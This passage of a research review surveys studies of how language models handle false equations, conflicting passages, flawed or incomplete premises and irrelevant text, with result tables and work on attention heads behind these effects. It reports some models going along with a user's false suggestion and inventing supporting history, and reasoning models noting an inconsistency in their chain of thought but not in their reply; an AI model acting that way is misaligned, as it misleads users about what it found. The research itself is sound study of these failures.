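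| Mixtral-8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 82.5% |

When the models were not warned, the false equations lowered their accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points. Telling them to point out and correct errors helped five of the models and hurt the other three. Even with that instruction, relative losses ranged from 10.02% for GPT-4o-mini (about 10 points) to 72.20% for Mixtral-8×7B (about 56 points). The version of the study published at EMNLP 2025 adds reasoning models and reports smaller losses of 4.30 to 19.97%. A question's difficulty for a model did not correlate significantly with the model's loss of accuracy.

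Telling the models to follow the equations changed accuracy by no more than about 7 points in either direction, so following them was already close to the default. The prompt may have encouraged the models to trust the equations, because in the version without a warning, its one worked example supplied correct ones.

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label what the models wrote, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. Without a warning, the models tried to correct the equations in 14.50% of cases and got the correction right in 9.75%. With the instruction, they got it right in 48.25%. In another 34.75%, they tried but left some errors or introduced new ones, and in the remaining 17.00% they didn't try.

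A wrong correction is a confident false statement, so these labels give some evidence about hallucination as well as accuracy. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction raised the share of responses containing a correction from 2.25% to 51.50%, but almost all of the additional corrections were wrong. The model copied the form of a correction from the prompt's example but could not supply the right content.

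### How much a good correction helps

To measure how much an accurate correction helps, Feng and colleagues wrote the first step of the answer themselves for the three smaller Llama models. When this step corrected every false equation, accuracy rose to about 47% for the 1B model, 71% for the 3B and 77% for the 11B, still 11 to 25 points below the models' accuracy with no false equations. The false equations remained in the input and may have continued to influence the later steps. The inserted step could also have lowered accuracy because the models had not worded it themselves.

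The content of the correction mattered. A first step that replaced the user's equations with other wrong ones, or affirmed the user's equations as correct, helped the two larger models much less and made the smallest one worse.

Valid corrections worked best in the first tenth of the solution. They worked less well later, probably because the model had already written several steps that relied on the false equations. For the 1B model, a valid correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

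Feng's group used these findings to train GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples whose solutions begin by correcting false equations. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after training.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | No false equations | False equations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.03% | 85.64% |
| Untrained, told to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| Trained | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| Trained and told to correct errors | 95.71% | 95.68% |

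Training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the instruction alone did not. Feng and colleagues report that, in the best result, the trained model's accuracy was just 0.03% lower with misinformation than without it. Its accuracy with misinformation was still 2.35 points below the untrained model's accuracy without it. The 0.03% gap is small partly because training made the model slightly worse at questions without false equations.

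When the trained model was also told to correct errors, it attempted a correction every time, and 80.37% of these corrections were right. Fewer than 5% of its final answers were wrong, so it must often have reached the right answer after a faulty correction. All of its training examples contained false equations, so it may have learned to "correct" any equation a user supplies. Testing it on correct equations from users would show whether it changes them to false ones.

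### Which passage wins when two disagree?

A model can check a false equation against its own knowledge of mathematics, but it may know nothing about the subject of two conflicting passages. Wu and colleagues found that placing a false document next to the true one lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. To study such cases more widely, Yang, Liu and their co-authors, a different group from the one behind GSM-DC, built ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 items. About 70% of the items come unaltered from existing datasets, and the rest include passages or dates that GPT-5 helped to write.

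The items are either reasoning tasks or summarisation tasks, and the two need different scores. In a reasoning task, the passages conflict but the question has one expected answer, while in a summarisation task the model should represent all the passages fairly.

Some reasoning items depend on dates. One asks which university a researcher, Alvaro Mata, attended in 2030. A passage about the early 2000s places him at Cleveland State University, while another, dated December 2038, mentions his 14 years at Macquarie University. Both passages can be true, but 14 years before 2038 is 2024, so the answer is Macquarie. Other items contain deliberate misinformation or sets of statements that lead to incompatible conclusions. Yang and colleagues report the following accuracies.

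| Model | Conflicting inferences | Misinformation | Conflicting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

These scores are low, but they don't show how much harm the conflicts did. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same questions without the conflicting passages, and the logic problems may be hard even with consistent input.

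The scoring also penalises some sensible replies. One question, which must be answered yes or no, is whether activating an enzyme, for example with the drug metformin, reduces lung scarring in mice. The answer is yes according to one passage and no according to two false ones written in the same scientific style. A careful reader with only these passages would report the disagreement, but the expected answer is "Yes". On some of the logic items, by contrast, "Uncertain" is available and correct.

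Yang and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the proportion of a response's claims that the supplied passages support. On the misinformation items, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness of the seven models (89.9%) but the second-lowest accuracy (38.6%). This is possible because a claim supported by a false passage counts as faithful even when it is wrong.

### The advantage of coming first

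For the summarisation tasks, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to the response. They used a separate small model to calculate how likely the response would be given various combinations of the passages. A passage's contribution is the weighted average increase in log-likelihood from adding it to each possible combination of the others, a quantity known as its Shapley value. They set negative contributions to zero, scaled the rest so that they add up to 1, and sorted these shares from smallest (p₁) to largest (pₙ). The score for n passages is then:

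Balance = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (2i − n − 1) pᵢ

Despite the name, a lower score means a more balanced response. The score is 0 if all the passages contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. With two passages, it equals the difference between their shares, so a 70–30 split gives 0.4.

The seven models scored between 0.20 and 0.42, with lower scores meaning more balance. Larger models were not always more balanced. GPT-OSS-120B was more balanced than GPT-OSS-20B on passages about people with the same name (0.32 against 0.40), but slightly less balanced on passages with different levels of detail (0.24 against 0.22).

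The first passage had the most influence in all seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution on items about people with the same name. These items have about three passages on average, so an equal share would be roughly a third. The first passage contributed 38.4% on items with different levels of detail and 35.0% on items with opposing viewpoints, where equal shares would be around 20%.

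Shuffling the passages didn't remove this advantage. Whichever passage came first still contributed 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4% on the three kinds of item. The order in which a search tool returns its results could therefore bias a summary, regardless of how good the sources are.

The human ratings show a milder imbalance, at least for opposing viewpoints. On these items, scores based on human ratings of three models were 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.31 to 0.37 from the automatic measure. The human ratings cover a smaller sample, and their scale runs from 1 to 5, so a passage that contributed nothing still gets a 1, which pushes the scores towards balance.

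The same bias may also lower accuracy on the reasoning tasks. Yang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for each passage alone, then shifted the activations for the combined passages towards the average of those recordings. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicting dates and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. A rival method that strengthens the influence of the passages as a whole, without balancing them, reached 34.7% and 31.8%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from increasing the passages' influence rather than from balancing them.

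It is still unclear whether a better prompt would produce fairer summaries. Yang and colleagues list a plain prompt and one that tells the model to treat all sources as equally important, but they don't compare the results. There is a more direct test of wording for mathematical problems.

### Do models object without being asked?

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often 15 models point out a flaw on their own and how often they do so when told to check for one. The researchers started with 1,200 mathematical problems at three levels of difficulty. They made half of the problems contradictory, either by adding a statement that clashed with an existing one or by inserting a conclusion that didn't follow from the stated facts. They kept the other half sound but supplied a faulty solution with each problem. The model then had to continue the solution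 or answer a different question on the same topic.

In one example, half of a library's 50 books are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. One sample response uses the 10% figure without mentioning the contradiction and answers that there are 20 Spanish books. Another tells the user about the contradiction, assumes that the later figure is right, and answers 15.

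The table shows results for some of the models. A response counted as an objection only if another model, o3-mini, judged that the response had correctly identified the flaw. The lengths are average token counts for the easiest problems.

| Model | Objects unprompted | Objects when told to check | Length: sound problem | Length: flawed problem | Length: flawed, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
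| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 24.7% | 70.0% | 255 | 347 | 522 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
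| o3-mini (reasoning) | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |

Without being told to check, no model objected to more than 40.5% of the flawed problems. When told to check, all 15 objected to more than half. The most extreme case was o4-mini, which rose from 4.0% to 74.2%, so it could find most of the flaws it had not mentioned unprompted. Models were better at spotting direct contradictions than faulty inferences or faulty steps in a solution.

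Some reasoning models mentioned an inconsistency in the input in their chain of thought but not in their reply. To a user who sees only the reply, this is the same as silently accepting one of the conflicting claims.

The instruction to check might also make models find errors in sound problems. Li and colleagues gave it only with flawed problems, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Feng's results are weak evidence of some harm, since the instruction to correct errors lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions without false equations by about 2 points.

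### Questions with a missing fact

A question can also be impossible to answer because it leaves something out. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define this precisely. Let F(P, Q) be the set of logically valid answers to a question Q given premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one removed. The pair P′ and Q has a missing premise if:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

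The problem no longer has exactly one answer once the information is removed, as when Ana's problem omits the price of a pen.

Fan's group removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K arithmetic problems and checked by hand that the altered problems were unsolvable. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each response identified the missing number and either declined to answer or asked for it.

| Model | Length: complete problem | Length: fact missing | Declined or asked when fact missing |
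|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The ordinary models wrote slightly less when a fact was missing, while the reasoning models wrote between two and five times as much. Most of the reasoning models were also less likely to decline to answer. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much, but it declined more often than any other model in the table. These models declined at most 1.4% of the complete problems, so they weren't declining at random.

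Models recognised that a fact was missing more often when the gap was obvious. When Fan and colleagues attached a question about pencils to a story about cookies, most models declined more than 80% of the time. On 58 competition problems with a fact missing, the best model, Gemma-2-27B, declined only 38.5% of the time, and it also declined 11.5% of the complete versions.

Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 only "What is the value of a?" It generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2. They report that reasoning models often identified early on that something was missing, but then reread the question, tried to guess what the user had meant, and questioned their own conclusion. On that account, the models' mistake was to continue after identifying the problem.

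### Does more reasoning help or compound the error?

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Qwen3, because the same model can run with thinking on or off. In Li's experiment, turning thinking on raised unprompted objections by 10.6 points for the largest version, 7.6 for the middle one and 6.2 for the smallest. The smaller losses that Feng and colleagues found for thinking models also suggest that reasoning helps, although those models may differ from the others in more than their reasoning.

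Thinking no longer helped Qwen3 when the prompt included an instruction to check for flaws. The largest version flagged flaws about equally often with thinking on or off, and the two smaller ones did slightly worse with it on. The short instruction improved results far more than thinking did, and it used far fewer tokens.

In other comparisons, the model that reasons less did better. DeepSeek-R1 objected unprompted about half as often as DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's responses recognised missing facts 24.6% of the time, against 44.0% for the ordinary Instruct version. The models in each pair were trained differently, so the length of the reasoning may not explain these results. The reasoning models could have learned to always give an answer, since developers typically train reasoning on problems that have one.

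In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues found that slow-thinking models answering questions about images were more prone to invent plausible falsehoods when the image was incomplete or misleading. Feng's finding that late corrections help less suggests that extra reasoning steps could worsen hallucination in text as well.

How a model uses extra reasoning seems to matter more than how much it does. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to check for errors, its responses to the easiest flawed problems shrank from 2,590 tokens to 1,014, close to the 956 it used for sound ones. Across all the problems, its objection rate rose from 19.6% to 67.7%. R1 evidently didn't need the extra 1,600 tokens to find the flaws. Without the instruction, it may have used them to try to solve the faulty problems, because nothing in the prompt indicated that pointing out a fault was an acceptable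 answer.

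## Why does irrelevant or false text change the answer inside the model?

Extra text changes the answer in two ways. Words in the input become more likely to appear in the output, even if they are irrelevant to the question, and the right answer can become less likely even when the text suggests no alternative. Researchers have traced part of both effects to small groups of model components and reversed some of the damage by editing those components. Most of this work used open models with no more than 13 billion parameters. Researchers mainly measured probabilities and accuracy, and examined hallucination only in the work on false premises.

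### How a model arrives at its next word

For each token in the input, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position. Each layer adds to these lists. An attention head moves information between positions by mixing information from the current position and earlier ones, then adding the result to the current position's state. Its attention weights, which add up to 1, set each position's share of the mixture. Other components, called MLPs, work on one position at a time and can add associated information, such as facts about Germany at the word "Germany". Llama-3.1-8B, used in several experiments below, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

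At the last position, the model converts the final state into a score for every token it could write next. This score is the token's logit, ℓ, and it determines the token's probability:

P(t) = e^ℓ(t) / Σ e^ℓ(w)

The sum runs over all tokens w, so a token can become less likely because its own logit falls or because other logits rise. If its logit falls by 1, its odds against any token whose logit is unchanged drop to about 37% of what they were.

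### Any word in the input becomes likelier

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' logits on simple factual questions with and without a short text placed before the question. In all five models tested, the added text raised the logits of the words it contained, an effect the paper calls contextual entrainment. Relevance can't explain this, because it happens even with a single random word. Putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

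How much a word's logit rises still depends on the meaning of the text. A false sentence, such as one saying that bananas are green inside, raised the logit of its key word more than the true version did, although the question was about mangoes. True sentences on the same topic sometimes helped. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

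To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each head, aiming to remove as much entrainment as possible while switching off few heads. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The added text raised the distracting word's average logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with all heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with those 36 off. The right answer still ranked first on average in every condition, so entrainment alone wasn't enough to change the model's preferred answer on these easy questions.

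In other cases, it can be enough to change the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences from the input also become more likely. They also measured what happened when models freely answered questions such as which country Tokyo is in. The table gives accuracy for both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the average for six models, three of which are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

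| Text before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| True, about something else ("Paris is part of France") | 44.7% | 73.0% | 55.9% |
| False, about the subject ("Tokyo is part of France") | 22.4% | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 75.4% | 80.8% | 69.8% |

Instruction tuning reduced the damage considerably but did not remove it. Liu and Chu found attention heads that contribute to entrainment across many kinds of fact, whereas Niu and colleagues had found a different set for each kind. Switching off these shared heads, 2 to 4% of the total, cut entrainment by about half.

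It is unclear whether larger models resist false text better. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested an older family of models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false sentence raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. In newer families, Liu and Chu found that the boost to a false sentence as a whole increased slightly with size.

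### Why Berlin loses support

Entrainment explains how other words come to compete with the right answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, studies why the right answer's own logit falls. Its example places various texts before the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The last column of the table below converts each change in Berlin's logit into a change in its odds against a word whose logit stayed the same.

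| Text before the prompt | Kind | Change in Berlin's logit | Berlin's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Helpful | +4.8 | about 120 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 | 6 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 | 0.10 |
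| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers Berlin's logit almost as much as the false one does, though it names no other city. This is a single example, and the average effects are smaller. Across the factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 0.4 to 1.5 in four models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9.

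Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect through the model in stages, first checking whether the irrelevant text disrupts the information about Germany. By their measure, it does not, since the MLPs add much the same facts at "Germany" with or without the text. The MLPs also add associations at "Computers".

Some heads then copy content from the irrelevant text to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. A more selective group of heads, in the middle layers, gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a helpful sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated text.

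That selectivity does not stop irrelevant or false text from lowering the right answer's logit. In the middle third of the layers, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the combined output of all the attention heads at the last position with their output when the prompt had no extra text. In four of the five models, this reversed 41 to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit. It also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence, so it would be a poor remedy. Blocking the same heads from attending to the extra text raised the logit by at most 0.17.

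They therefore looked for individual heads that were linked to the loss, using this score:

score = average of a × max(0, c_clean − c_noisy)

Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and c is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured both without and with that text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the right answer less when that text is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest scorers intrusion heads.

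They then split each head's output into the part it read from the irrelevant text and the part it read from the rest of the input. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on Berlin, the right answer. Berlin lost support because the second part promoted it less than before. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the irrelevant text directly accounted for 74% of the support that distracting words gained and about 1% of the support that the right answer lost.

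The answer may change partly because attention weights add up to 1, so attention to "Computers" leaves less for everything else. This can't be the full explanation, because in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B almost all of the diverted attention came from a marker at the start of the text rather than from the question. The largest loss was in what the attention heads read from the last position itself, which suggests that earlier layers had already changed the state there.

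Some of the damage attributed to irrelevant content, and possibly much of it, comes from having any additional text in front of the question. When Kukreja and colleagues compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the distracting words still gained support, but the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably.

In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Chance would give an average overlap of less than one head, so the two groups appear unrelated. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other.

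### Masking ten heads, and replacing the whole state

For each model, Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, excluding heads that help the model use relevant text. They blocked the selected heads from attending to the context when the model predicted each word. They chose the heads on factual questions and reused them on four other tasks: GSM-IC and GSM-DC, the arithmetic tests with distractors; HotpotQA, whose questions each need two supporting passages; and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions.

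They also tried a much more drastic change, which they call an oracle. They ran the model on the clean question, copied its entire internal state at the last position in a late layer, and pasted that state into the run on the noisy question. They repeated this for every token the model generated.

Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that an intervention restores. On GSM-IC, Mistral-7B scored 66% on clean problems, 38% with distractors, and 51% with distractors and the ten-head mask. The mask restored 13 of the 28 lost points, a recovery of 46%.

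| Task | About 10 heads masked | Top 20 heads masked | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads did worse than masking ten, probably because the larger set included heads that also retrieve useful information.

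The ten-head mask recovered 57% on average, but results varied widely. On HotpotQA, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18% to 47% with eight irrelevant paragraphs, but with four, accuracy stayed at 44%. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models. For PubMedQA, the paper's appendix reports a recovery of 45.3% instead of 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. The recovery figures also exclude cases where the added text did no harm. In one of these, the mask lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on PubMedQA from 66% to 57%.

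The oracle shows that the damage is present in the state at the last position and that replacing this state can reverse it. It can't serve as a remedy because it requires the clean version of the question, which anyone who has it could simply give to the model. High recovery is not very surprising, since in Llama-3.1-8B the replacement took place at layer 30 of 32, after the model had done most of the computation for choosing the next word.

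The mask doesn't require a clean run, but someone has to specify which part of the input is context. It doesn't distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. When Kukreja and colleagues combined irrelevant and helpful text and masked both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

The analysis of the internal components used five open base models: GPT-2 XL and four with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model. The oracle worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only about six of the ten selected heads were the same. It is unclear whether the mask would work equally well in current chat models.

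### Earlier work on false premises

In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) had already found a small set of attention heads linked to false premises. They studied questions such as one that assumes Einstein won his Nobel Prize in 1920 instead of 1921. They kept only facts that the model had given correctly when asked directly, so ignorance couldn't explain a wrong answer. Even so, Llama-2-13B-chat gave the true fact in only 24.3% of its replies to false-premise questions about films.

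To find the responsible heads, the researchers replaced the false detail with a placeholder and recorded every head's output. They then ran the original question again, swapping in one head's recorded output at a time, and measured how much more likely the true fact became. The most influential heads were mostly in the first half of the 7B model's layers. In the examples the researchers inspected, these heads attended mainly to nearby words, so they processed the false year without connecting it to Einstein.

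Yuan and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero at the false detail, for 5 heads in the 7B model and 15 or 20 in the 13B model. They counted a reply as free of hallucination if it contained the true fact.

| Model and questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, films | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, films | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, prizes | 14.4% | 38.6% |
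| Llama-2-13B-chat, prizes | 4.8% | 24.3% |

Constraining randomly chosen heads made almost no difference on the film questions. However, this method also depends on identifying the false words, and a system that can identify them could correct the user directly.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in six more recent models with up to 70 billion parameters. They selected neurons (the individual units inside the MLPs) whose activity predicted hallucinations on trivia questions. Amplifying these neurons, which were fewer than 0.1% of the total, generally made the models accept more false premises and misleading text, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. The same neurons also affected compliance with harmful requests, so they probably reflect a broader tendency to go along with the user.

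Attention heads may have less stable roles than labels such as "false-premise head" imply. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which heads that favoured the input and heads that favoured learned knowledge switched roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Editing a single head may therefore work on one set of questions and fail on another.

### What this implies for summaries

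None of these experiments tested summaries, so the implications below are inferences. A summary that replaces the noisy text should prevent both effects during the answering step, provided it contains everything the question needs and none of the noise. The copying heads and intrusion heads could not attend to the sentence about computers because it would be gone. The input would then be close to that of the clean run that supplies the oracle's state, but the model can write the summary without already having the clean question.

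The model still has to read the noisy text to write the summary. Entrainment should make irrelevant words more likely to appear in the summary, and any that do will affect the answering step. Leaving a little noise may do almost as much harm as leaving a lot. In the factual tests by Kukreja and colleagues, the right answer's logit stopped falling once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens. But on HotpotQA, accuracy kept falling as they added paragraphs, so partial cleaning would probably help more there.

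A summary could easily keep a false statement that is relevant to the question, such as the claim in Ana's problem that half a dozen is five. Even a summary that says the claim is wrong contains the word "five", and entrainment would make the model more likely to repeat it. A summary that gives only the corrected number would avoid this, but the reader wouldn't learn that the input contained an error.

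Appending the summary leaves the noise in the input, so both effects can continue. The summary might compensate by restating the useful facts. The +4.8 for the helpful sentence about Berlin probably overstates this benefit, because that sentence contains the answer, while a summary of a reasoning problem usually contains only the facts needed to work it out. An appended summary also makes the input longer, which may do slight harm, as neutral filler did.

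In the closest test of appending, Liu and Chu gave models their own earlier answers. Accuracy changed by no more than 4 points in five of the six models, but fell from 80.8% to 53.2% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Those texts were answers, not summaries, but the result suggests that text a model wrote itself can also distract it.

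## Does summarising or rewriting noisy input first improve the answer?

Telling a model to rewrite noisy input before answering usually raises its accuracy, but only by a few percentage points. In a test of 14 models, the average gain was 1.7 points on very noisy arithmetic problems and close to zero on clean ones. Training models to rewrite, or having a stronger model write the summary, produced larger gains, though summarising accounts for only part of those gains. Almost all of this research measured accuracy rather than hallucination.

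### Three methods from 2023

In System 2 Attention, Weston and Sukhbaatar's method for replacing the input, the model first extracts the unbiased part of the user's text and restates the question separately. It then answers from that text alone. For arithmetic problems, the model is instructed to extract the relevant part instead.

The main test used Llama-2-70B-chat and 200 trivia questions to which the user had added an opinion, and GPT-4 graded the answers. One user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar, and suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed and invented a history of Depp's time in the band. When it first rewrote the question without the suggestion, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

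| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Original text and extract (appending) | 74.5% |
| Extract only (replacing) | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Replacing the original input with the rewritten version recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Appending the rewritten version to the original achieved only about two-thirds of that gain, as one would expect if the model still repeats words that remain in its input. These results are also some evidence about factual errors, because a wrong answer to a trivia question is usually a confident false statement. On the arithmetic problems in GSM-IC, replacing the input raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the distractor was on topic.

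Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *R3 Prompting*, kept the original problem in the prompt and added notes to it. The model first lists the sentences it needs, then turns them into variables such as "number of pennies Mary had = 38", and finally solves the problem. With GPT-3.5, the method averaged 85.8% on five sets of arithmetic problems containing irrelevant information, 3.3 points more than the best rival prompt, although the abstract gives 3.7. It also scored slightly higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on the clean problems in GSM8K (80.1% against 78.9%).

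Tian and colleagues also examined 50 of the method's mistakes, all on short problems. Half were calculation errors. In 36% the selection step had kept an irrelevant sentence, and in 4% it had left out a necessary one. The worked examples in the prompt had pointed out the same kinds of irrelevant sentence that appeared in the tests, which is more help than a model would normally get.

Chain-of-Note, another method from 2023, applies a similar idea to retrieved documents. The model writes a short note on each document, assessing whether it helps with the question, then answers. The Chain-of-Note paper reports that this improved answers when the retrieved documents were irrelevant.

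### Arithmetic problems at five levels of noise

These early tests mostly added one or two irrelevant sentences or an opinion. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of noise in *GSM-Noise*. They turned school arithmetic problems into 220 templates, which a program filled in with new names and numbers. For each template, they wrote two to four irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic and one or two on another topic. The program then added noise at one of five levels.

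| Level | Chance of adding each irrelevant sentence | Chance of a typo or grammar error in each sentence | Chance of stray symbols at each character | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.4% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 1.2% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% | Yes |

The program put no symbols in the numbers and always left the question at the end, so the noise should not change the right answer.

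In one example, a couple books a hotel at $324 a night for five nights and gets a 35% discount. The noisy version mentions the discount before the booking and scatters symbols through the text. It also adds that the price includes a free breakfast worth $34 per person per day, and that the couple has monthly savings of $2,212. A model that reasons directly from this version subtracts $340 for the breakfasts from the $1,620 bill, applies the discount to the rest and answers $832. If it rewrites the problem first, it drops the breakfast and the savings, puts the booking before the discount, and takes 35% off $1,620 to get $1,053.

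The model does all of this in one response. Write T for the instruction to refine the problem, x for the noisy problem, q for the refined version, z for the reasoning and y for the answer:

q ~ M(T, x)

z ~ M(T, x, q)

y ~ M(T, x, q, z)

The noisy problem x appears in every line, so this is a form of appending.

Level 5 is much noisier than most real questions. Zhang and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to check long messages people had sent to ChatGPT for the same faults. It found irrelevant information in about 10% of messages over 300 words and 13% of those over 1,000, whereas every Level 5 problem contains at least three irrelevant sentences. Badly ordered statements were more common, appearing in 28% and 50% of the messages respectively.

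### What the instruction to rewrite achieved

The table compares an ordinary chain of thought with rewriting first, using no worked examples. Each level has about 440 test problems.

| Model | Clean: ordinary → rewriting | Level 5: ordinary → rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.91% → 7.45% | 1.36% → 1.82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.95% → 24.77% | 12.50% → 17.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.92% → 26.36% | 14.32% → 17.50% |
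| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.27% → 76.59% | 68.41% → 73.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.50% → 36.14% | 20.23% → 17.95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.73% → 58.41% | 33.64% → 34.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.82% → 71.82% | 56.14% → 62.05% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.86% → 84.55% | 81.36% → 83.41% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 84.60% → 84.32% | 85.68% → 86.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.18% → 60.45% | 39.77% → 42.50% |
| GPT-4o | 88.86% → 87.50% | 83.18% → 80.91% |
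| GPT-4o-mini | 80.00% → 81.59% | 71.59% → 72.27% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 87.50% → 88.41% | 85.00% → 85.91% |
| Claude 3.5 | 87.95% → 83.64% | 82.27% → 82.73% |

Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains of 2–12% from this prompt. Across all five noise levels, rewriting raised accuracy fairly consistently, in 53 of the 70 comparisons, and lowered it in 14. The average gain was 1.9 points, near the bottom of the reported range.

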